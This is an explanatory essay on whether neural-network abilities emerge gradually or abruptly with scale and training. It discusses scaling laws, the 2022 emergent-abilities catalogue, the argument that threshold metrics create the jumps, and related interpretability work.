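# Does understanding in neural networks emerge gradually or through abrupt transitions?

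## What does it mean for a network to come to understand something gradually or abruptly?

Artificial neural networks are computing systems that learn their abilities from examples, without a programmer writing down the rules. On many tasks their performance improves gradually. On others it stays near the level of guessing for a long time and then rises quickly, either as one network trains for longer or as developers build larger ones. Some researchers think a network acquires something new during these rises, while others think the rises are a by-product of how people score and plot the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that individual capabilities can jump while overall performance improves steadily, and that experts still disagree on how unpredictable the jumps are, which makes it hard to plan for strategically important abilities.

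Researchers disagree partly because they use "understanding" in at least three senses and "abrupt" in at least four, and because their graphs do not all have the same quantity on the x-axis.

### How a network learns

A neural network is made up of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and puts out a single number, which goes on to other units. The weights, together with some added constants, are the network's parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

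A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. After "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. In one training step, the computer averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce that average, and changes each parameter slightly in that direction. Training repeats this step many times on new batches.

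The standard design for a language model, the transformer, represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention heads do this mixing. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The pronoun could mean the chicken (too tired) or the road (too wide), so its representation has to draw on both nouns. An attention head computes a matching score between "it" and each token up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the tokens' information. The original transformer had eight parallel heads in each layer. Each head has its own parameters, so heads can specialize in different relations between words.

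Loss falls steadily as developers train models with more parameters, data and computation. A scaling law is a formula for this relationship. Its simplest form is L(N) = (c/N)^α, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. Every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by the same factor, so if α were 0.1, the loss would fall to 79 per cent of its previous value each time. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and the number of computing operations. But a scaling law describes average loss over all kinds of text, not performance on any one task. CSET describes performance on single tasks as choppier than the loss, and the debate about sudden abilities grew out of that contrast.

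### Behaviour, generalization and mechanism

In the weakest sense, a network understands addition if it gives correct answers, and a network that has only memorized every sum in its training data would meet this standard. A stricter sense requires generalization, meaning correct answers to sums that were not in the training data. The strictest sense depends on whether some set of parts inside the network carries out a procedure for addition, and on which procedure it is. Mechanistic interpretability investigates this by studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

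Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. In grokking, a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, so its answers to new cases improve while its answers to the training cases stay right. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes this from "abrupt learning", a sudden drop in the training loss. The two can look similar on a graph even though different things are improving.

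Behaviour can also change without any change in the parameters. According to CSET, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks without further training. Someone who tested the model only before and after the new instruction would record a large gain in ability, even though the network had learned nothing in between.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of the mechanism. It analyses a two-layer linear network in which the first layer applies a matrix W₁ to the input and the second applies W₂ to the result. If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, Q and its inverse cancel. The output stays the same for every possible input, but the representation between the layers changes. Small changes of this kind can continue indefinitely, so the inner representation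 can drift while behaviour and generalization stay the same. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, the researchers chose a solution in which the items' inner representations trace the shape of an elephant. Low error on new cases did not determine the representation, but robustness to noise in the parameters did. These networks are much simpler than a transformer, though simulations with nonlinear networks supported the analysis. The demonstration also shows only that representations can drift this way, not that they do in ordinary training.

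Even perfect knowledge of a system's behaviour may not reveal its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two small systems whose outputs follow exactly the same law at a chosen delay. One has four units that feed signals back to each other, and the other passes signals down a chain. A measure of how far a system works as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the looped system and zero for the chain. Inputs and outputs at that delay cannot distinguish the two systems, however many trials are run, but recordings from a single interior unit distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

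The most important case for sudden learning is one where a network's internals change before its performance does. The blog essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes networks learning a parity task, in which the answer depends on whether a count of ones is odd or even. The error fell abruptly, but the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing more gradually. Whether the networks learned parity suddenly depends on whether "learning" means the drop in error or the growth of those weights.

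### What lies along the bottom of the graph

Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a claim about a sudden ability is incomplete without the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule. Readers most easily overlook the sequence, because graphs of learning look alike whatever the sequence is.

When a graph's horizontal axis shows training time, its points are checkpoints, copies of one network saved at successive moments, so it makes sense to speak of the network acquiring something. If the axis shows scale instead, each point is a separate network, trained from its own random starting numbers. A line from a model with 13 billion parameters to one with 175 billion connects two separately trained networks, rather than two stages of one network's growth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which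 people had only ever built large models. Those models would have the same abilities, but nobody would have seen a jump. A jump across scale is therefore a fact about a family of models, and it doesn't tell us how any one of them learned.

A skill may seem to appear abruptly as network size increases, even if every network learns it gradually during training. This could happen if larger networks start learning the skill earlier and developers train all the networks for the same number of steps. If training ends before the small networks have started learning the skill but after the large ones have finished, a plot of skill against size may seem to show a sudden jump.

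Researchers seldom plot ability against the amount of training data, though it is a separate measure of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, which gave the debate its vocabulary, plots ability against computing operations or parameters. The curves have much the same shape either way, because most of the model families increased both roughly in proportion. The paper leaves out data because many families trained every size of model on the same number of examples. Conclusions about "scale" from that period are therefore mainly about the effect of larger networks, and less about the effect of more text.

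### Steep, discontinuous, unpredictable, different in kind

A curve is steep where it rises a lot over a short stretch of the horizontal axis. The parity essay compares this to an athlete in training, whose jump height grows smoothly while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Steepness is a matter of degree and depends on the units.

Discontinuity is stricter than abruptness, because it requires a jump from one value to another with no values in between. People often use the word loosely. The Stanford course slides *Emergent abilities* (2026) describe a curve as potentially "very discontinuous" although its formula has no break anywhere. Literal breaks are rare during training. Each step changes the weights slightly, and the network's output probabilities normally shift only slightly with them, even if its top-ranked answer flips from wrong to right. It is more useful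 to ask whether something changes fast compared with what came before and after. A gain of 60 percentage points within 2,000 steps is unremarkable in a run of 3,000 steps, but abrupt in a run of 100,000 steps where the other 98,000 added ten points in total.

Whether a rise in performance is unpredictable depends on the forecaster as well as the curve. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) rightly lists unpredictability separately from sharpness, because a steep curve is easy to predict for anyone who has its formula. In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei considers the objection that a model's score is unlikely to jump from 50 to 90 per cent when it grows from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001 parameters. He grants that the rise may be smooth if one zooms in far enough, but replies that performance is flat below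 some size, and no one extending that flat line would have expected the rise. This is a fair defence of unpredictability, but it gives up the claim of discontinuity, so the two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

The last sense is a difference in kind. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, whom CSET quotes, defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects that in the sciences the term has a more rigorous basis than sudden appearance or an observer's surprise. A performance curve, however steep, cannot establish whether a change is one of kind. Zhao reserves the term "mechanistically emergent" for cases where the large model works by a qualitatively different mechanism, and asks for evidence from interventions, such as disabling a part and checking whether the ability disappears.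 Under that definition, the new mechanism could form slowly.

### One curve on two axes

How much of a jump the eye sees depends on the axis and on the number of models tested. The Stanford slides supply a convenient S-shaped curve, which in its simplest version reads

accuracy = exp(−35/N),

with N in billions of parameters. The constant 35 is chosen for illustration. The formula gives practically zero at 1 billion parameters, 3 per cent at 10 billion, 70 per cent at 100 billion and 97 per cent at 1,000 billion.

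On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000 billion parameters, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, accuracy stays below 1 per cent until 7.6 billion parameters, which is 29 per cent of the way across. The reader sees a long flat stretch and then a climb. On a linear axis over the same range, the flat stretch takes up less than 1 per cent of the width. Accuracy seems to shoot up from the left edge, and two thirds of the plot is a plateau above 90 per cent. The rise looks as steep as before, but it no longer comes as a surprise because the flat stretch before it is barely visible. The range also matters. On a linear axis that ends at 20 billion, the flat stretch fills more than a third of the width.

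Sampling has an even larger effect. The table gives the largest difference in accuracy between two neighbouring models in tests of four or forty sizes between 1 and 1,000 billion.

| Spacing of the sizes | Models tested | Largest difference between neighbours | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratios (even on a logarithmic axis) | 4 | 67 points | 10 to 100 billion |
| Equal ratios | 40 | 7 points | around 35 billion |
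| Equal steps (even on a linear axis) | 4 | 90 points | 1 to 334 billion |
| Equal steps | 40 | 27 points | 1 to 27 billion |

With forty models, each 19 per cent larger than the one before, the jump becomes a gradual slope, but nobody trains model families with sizes that close together. Wei defends the logarithmic axis on the grounds that developers scale up by multiplication, citing Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. He also replotted one of the disputed curves on a linear axis and still found the spike, between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The choice of axis alone therefore does not account for the jumps, and sparse sampling is the more serious worry.

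*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, a model with 13 billion 8 per cent of the time, and one with 175 billion 80 per cent of the time. The smooth curve above gives 0.3 per cent at 6 billion, 7 per cent at 13 billion and 82 per cent at 175 billion. A leap between the two larger models would fit these three figures just as well, so the match does not prove that arithmetic improves along the curve. Testing a model with 50 billion parameters could distinguish the two explanations, because the smooth curve gives 50 per cent at that size, while a leap would leave the model near 8 or near 80 per cent.

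## Which abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew?

The claim has its roots in physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued against the assumption that anyone who knows the laws of particles can work out how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia, which is shaped like a pyramid, turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so it keeps its handedness. The same laws apply to all three. Anderson wrote that in very large systems, changes of this sort become mathematically sharp phase transitions, but he made no claim about how steeply a curve should rise. His main point was that knowing the laws is not enough to explain how a large system behaves. For example, physicists took 30 years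 to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined a similar gap in language models, whose loss changes smoothly while their performance on single tasks changes unevenly. They argued that any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change fast while the average changes slowly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

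Besides three-digit addition, they gave two examples. The first is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the one with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. The second is programming, where the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when Google doubled a model from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. The programming example is weaker than it looks, because a success rate that grew in proportion to size would also double at that step and look flat before it.

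Google researchers asked colleagues elsewhere for tasks that might reveal such changes, and 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks into BIG-bench, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). In one task, a model has to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense, moderately complex ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one answered *Finding Nemo*. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that the team found "breakthroughs", or rapid jumps in performance at some threshold size, on about 5 per cent of the tasks. When the team offered film titles as multiple-choice options in the emoji task, performance improved more gradually.

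### The 2022 catalogue

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* grouped these cases under the term "emergent abilities". It calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concludes that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Wei later agreed with Tal Linzen that stating a minimum size would help, because almost every task meets the definition if "smaller" includes models with one or two parameters.

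Most of the cases involve few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few worked examples before the question without changing the model's parameters. For each case, the table lists the largest model that scored near chance and the next larger model, which scored above chance. OpenAI built the GPT-3 models, DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built LaMDA and PaLM.

| Test | Family | Near chance (parameters) | Above chance (parameters) | Training operations of the second model | Increase in operations |
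|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 2-fold |
| BIG-bench arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5-fold |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43-fold |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66-fold |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9-fold |

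In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed an architecture that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times as many training operations as the largest GPT-3. This is the catalogue's best evidence of unpredictability, because experts had seen the flat curve and proposed a remedy other than scale.

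Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work step by step, beat direct answering on mathematical word problems only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. It made small models' answers worse, which Wei attributes to the models losing track of their own reasoning. But writing out steps had no single critical scale. When researchers trained models to show their working for eight-digit additions, it already helped at 40 million parameters and 9 × 10¹⁹ training operations, over a thousand times less computation.

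Two of the paper's authors also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, every model stayed at chance, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. Almost a third of the tasks were therefore emergent, compared with the 5 per cent that counted as breakthroughs. The share was higher partly because 42 of the 67 emerged only with PaLM, and partly because the two authors used a looser criterion, "near-random" performance, which they acknowledge is a matter of judgement. The two classifications also differ on individual tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the BIG-bench team rated a task on the periodic table as a breakthrough, but the 2022 list classes it as improving smoothly. The emergent tasks had little in common. Some of the first examples were arithmetic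 tasks, but a relatively low share of the mathematical tasks were emergent.

### Few models, trained once

PaLM came in three sizes, Gopher and Chinchilla in four each, and GPT-3 in eight. No Gopher model has between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so Gopher's MMLU scores cannot show whether performance jumped or rose steadily. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is much better evidence of a fast rise, because the number of training operations only doubled. However, the threshold depends on how much accuracy is required. The catalogue puts it at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 still got 92 per cent of three-digit additions wrong, and requiring mostly correct answers would put it higher.

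The catalogue also lists only one training run for each size, so its curves cannot separate the effect of size from that of the random seed. Other factors sometimes changed along with size. For example, the Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters was trained on nearly seven times as much text as the one with 7.1 billion. Many of the tests also used threshold metrics, which critics say produce the jumps.

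The scale at which an ability appears also differs between model families. LaMDA needed about five times as many training operations as GPT-3 before it began to succeed at arithmetic. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Part of that contrast comes from measuring scale by parameters, since the smaller PaLM was trained on much more text than GPT-3 and used only 8 per cent fewer operations. But LaMDA used almost twice as many operations as this PaLM model and still failed, so something other than scale must have mattered. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* suggests that PaLM had better data, with more program code and more languages, and a more convenient way of splitting numbers into digits. Nobody tested these differences one at a time, because training so many large models would have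 cost too much.

### Small models catch up

Later models lowered the thresholds much further. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) names PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU in 2022. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. Starting from PaLM overstates the change, since Gopher had already reached about 60 per cent with 280 billion parameters, but the reduction from Gopher is still 74-fold. In the 2022 comparison of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, no model of Phi-3-mini's size had done better than guessing.

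The reduction in training computation was smaller than the reduction in parameters. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training set of 3.3 trillion tokens. Using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7.5 × 10²² operations, 34 times fewer than PaLM and 7 times fewer than Gopher. That is between the amounts used for the models that failed MMLU in 2022 and the ones that passed, so Phi-3-mini is clearer evidence against a critical number of parameters than against a critical amount of computation. It also scored 69 per cent, well above Gopher. Microsoft credits the dataset, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text, and the estimate excludes the computation used to produce that text.

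The model size needed for instruction following fell even faster. Training on tasks phrased as instructions at first helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon made it work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) trained 36 models with 1 to 165 million parameters on simplified English. On tasks in equally simple language, and without worked examples, these models matched ones six times larger that had been trained on ordinary text. The size a model needs therefore depends partly on how much of the language it has to cover.

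*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) reports that, among open models released since 2023, the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark performance halves about every three months. The drop in parameter count from PaLM to Phi-3-mini is equivalent to a halving about every three and a half months.

The halving rule does not hold for factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, down to the work of little-cited researchers. A model cannot deduce such facts, so it has to store them. Earlier studies estimated that models can store two to four bits per parameter. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. The monthly gain was 0.0013, indistinguishable from zero, while the halving rule predicted 0.0129. Li discarded questions that a weaker reference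 model answered and a stronger one missed, which favours a tidy relation with size, but the contrast with reasoning benchmarks is still large.

Li's model of these scores also shows how accuracy can improve suddenly on each grade of question but gradually overall. Accuracy on each grade follows an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply at a different language model size. The average of the seven curves is close to a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

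The critical size for an ability therefore depends on how models are trained and tested, including the data, the architecture and the prompt. The 2022 paper already warned that its thresholds were not fixed properties of the abilities. Berti and colleagues describe a consistent result from Sun and Wang (2025), who pooled two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling would smooth out the jumps if each model family had its own threshold, so the result is evidence against a common critical size, but jumps within a family remain possible.

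### One ability or many?

Lu and colleagues accepted that scores had risen but doubted that the gains reflected so many separate abilities. They proposed that most of the catalogued abilities are instances of in-context learning, the capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, the team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without worked examples. The models did little better than guess on all but two tasks. One was about Hinduism and could be answered from memory, and the other was about the grammar of nonsense words, which requires a command of language but no reasoning.

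Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, often lets models do tasks without being given examples. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) investigated this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, using 90 instruction-tuned models. A tuned model's performance on a task correlated with that of its untuned original when the original was given examples. Without examples, the original stayed near chance. They conclude that scale makes models better at drawing on patterns in their training data and does not create emergent behaviour. But the same correlation would appear if the original model already had many separate abilities that both examples and tuning brought out. The models they tested also had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show what greater scale adds.

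The 2022 catalogue defined most of its cases by few-shot performance, so Lu's team tested a different claim when it removed the examples. If in-context learning underlies all of these cases, that would explain why so many tasks improved in the same large models, but not why examples start to help with arithmetic at one scale and with word meanings at another.

Berti and colleagues reply instead that newer models have made the findings out of date, and point to a score of 87.7 per cent by OpenAI's o3 on doctoral-level science questions. That does not answer the argument about in-context learning, because o3 had extensive further training, the influence Lu's team wanted to exclude. It does refute a forecast that accompanied the study. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) said that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills"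 and would remain controllable, predictable and safe. In the same year OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4 per cent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3 per cent for its GPT-4o, according to Stanford HAI. The conclusion about safety was doubtful even without these results, because if the right prompt can draw out an ability that a plain question does not, users may find abilities that the developers never tested.

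### What "emergent" means now

The 2022 definition is still the most common. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, adopts it and traces it back to Anderson. The 2022 definition requires only that an ability be absent in small models and present in large ones, but many later writers also require the ability to appear suddenly. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence*, most of the roughly 100 papers in Berti's survey equate emergence with discontinuous appearance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes capabilities that "appear suddenly" past a threshold of size or computation, but adds that the suddenness is disputed. Others use the word more loosely, for anything a model learns from predicting text without a developer having specified it.

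*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) proposes defining emergence by training loss instead of model size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition works better when the size threshold shifts, since a small model trained for long enough on good data can reach the same loss as a large one. But loss also depends on the text being predicted, so model families with different training data are hard to compare.

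Other recent definitions require more evidence. Zhao proposes repeating a test with different prompts, without worked examples, and separately for easy and hard questions, because mixing the two can create an apparent threshold. Berti and colleagues, following the complex-systems critics of the term, are most convinced by a compact inner mechanism that passes the kind of intervention test Zhao asks for. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but nobody has yet looked for it in most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue.

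## Are the jumps produced by the way performance is scored?

Many of the tests behind the 2022 catalogue used threshold metrics, which give no credit for nearly right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argued a year later that such metrics can produce the jumps by themselves. In their view, the models' outputs improve gradually with scale, and the sudden rise appears only when researchers score them this way.

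### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls with the number of parameters N as (c/N)^α. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, that probability is

p = exp(−(c/N)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the test counts it only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a wholly correct answer is about

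p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^α).

Token edit distance is a more lenient metric. It counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, and its average is about L(1 − p).

| Chance p of a correct token | 5-token answers wholly correct | Wrong tokens per 5-token answer | 10-token answers wholly correct | Wrong tokens per 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
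| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.1 |

As per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer falls from five to two, but exact-match accuracy rises by only 11 points. It rises by another 80 points as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99, although the average number of wrong tokens falls by less than two.

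Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent. If a model's errors cluster in the same answers, more answers will be wholly correct, so at a per-token accuracy of p = 0.8, up to 80 per cent of five-token answers could be right, instead of 33 per cent. They still assume independence because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

The Stanford curve exp(−35/N) has the same form, with α = 1 and L times c equal to 35. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves this kind of curve to the right without changing its steepness, which depends on α. For accuracy to rise from 10 to 50 per cent, the loss has to fall by a factor of 3.3, which takes 3.3 times as many parameters if α is 1 and about 160,000 times as many if α is 0.1. GPT-3's success at three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which would require an α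 of about 0.9. The loss on those digits must therefore have fallen much faster than the average loss on text does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* makes the related point that the loss on a task's answers differs from the average training loss, because loss varies between documents. The derivation assumes that the loss on every task falls smoothly, which a smooth average does not guarantee.

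The number of test questions matters too. A model with a probability p = 0.5 of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand entirely right. On a test with 100 questions, it would score zero about 90 per cent of the time, just like a model with no ability. With 1,000 questions it would still score zero 37 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. Some BIG-bench tasks are far too small to detect such low success rates, such as the one on logical arguments, which has only 32 questions.

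Multiplying probabilities cannot explain a jump on multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single token. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already made this point, calling metrics without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" because classification tasks also jump. But multiple-choice grading has its own threshold, since the model gets 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

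This explains a sudden change on one question better than a sudden change on a whole test. The total score rises gradually unless many questions cross the threshold at about the same scale. The grade is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

### The old results rescored

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that the public could then query, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased, but token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly.

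The researchers then kept exact match and generated more test questions. All the models now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a change of metric. Some of the earlier flat stretch had come from tests that were too small. But four models are too few to show how smooth the curve is. None had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap that includes 13 billion, where the jump starts according to the catalogue.

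*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already found signs of gradual improvement in the loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, three with written answers and three with multiple-choice ones. Among the smaller models, which all scored close to chance, the larger ones already had a lower loss on the correct answers. On the written tasks, however, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the score jumped. Wei later noted that the loss was slightly smoother than exact match for arithmetic, but still had a large kink for transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. The metric alone therefore cannot explain the jump in transliteration.

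The 2022 paper also used metrics that give partial credit for written answers, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that partial credit does not make a metric smooth. BLEU calculates how many single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words match a reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four results, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect copy of "hello there general" scores zero, because it has no run of four words. In simulations with one version of ROUGE, the score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. The reply considerably weakens the 2022 evidence, but it does not cover BLEURT.

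In their second test, they surveyed published BIG-bench results. For every combination of task, metric and model family, they divided the total rise in performance by the typical step between neighbouring models. Five models scoring 1, 2, 1, 2 and 60 per cent would get 59 on this measure, while five scoring 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 per cent would get 4. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a jump. Over 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had annotated by hand occurred under multiple-choice grading or exact match.

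That 92 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes without a base rate. If most tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, which reduces this problem because jumps could also have appeared under the other metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps will occur by chance among so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families multiply to 88,000.

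"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's outputs, which BIG-bench had published. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

A model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at answering questions. With four options, the usual version of the score adds up the squared errors on all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* points out that a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. It could therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning anything about the questions. On exams in English and Chinese, the Brier scores of the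 study's models fell for some time, but were no better than 0.75 until training loss reached the point where accuracy also started to rise.

LaMDA's loss curves may hide something similar. According to the 2022 analysis, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers on the three multiple-choice tasks at first moved together as the models grew, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. They separated only around the scale where accuracy rose substantially. Below that scale, the smooth improvement in loss is poor evidence that larger models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

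### Jumps made to order

For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any, by training image-processing networks of different sizes. One type compressed and reconstructed photographs. Its average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff rose sharply at a certain size. Another type, a transformer, classified handwritten characters. Its accuracy on single characters improved steadily, but a jump appeared when the researchers required several correct answers in a row. They produced the same effect with an older type of network and handwritten digits, especially when they tested only a few sizes.

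These experiments show that a metric can be enough to create a jump, since the researchers knew that the underlying error was smooth, but they cannot show that metrics caused the jumps in language models, where the underlying loss is in dispute. The paper is more careful than its title. It claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and allows that large language models may have emergent abilities.

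A jump in exact match alone is not evidence of a sudden change in the model. A smooth curve under another metric doesn't rule one out either, because a suitable transformation can straighten almost any rising curve. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since other studies have found sharp transitions with continuous metrics too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), for example, training runs still fall into two clusters under a continuous score.

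### Is exact match the wrong score?

Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under other metrics, but argues that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it isn't obvious how much credit 37 should get. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* makes the opposite case with 100 + 278, where 376 seems much closer to the correct answer, 378, than −9.34 does. Both examples are fair, but token edit distance does not measure numerical closeness. If each digit is one token, 376 and 978 are equally far from 378, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600.

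On the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had picked smooth metrics after seeing the jumps, while accuracy was a natural choice that people had made in advance. Another participant replied that partial credit is natural too, and that teachers mark answers right or wrong partly because it is easy and because they cannot see the probabilities in a student's head. The same participant predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing smooth progress on most benchmarks, which would be evidence against the charge that the metrics only worked in hindsight. Checking this prediction is a better test than arguing over which metric is more natural.

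The two sides are partly answering different questions. A continuous metric better shows whether a model changed gradually, while exact match often better shows whether it is useful. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the argument about scoring doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

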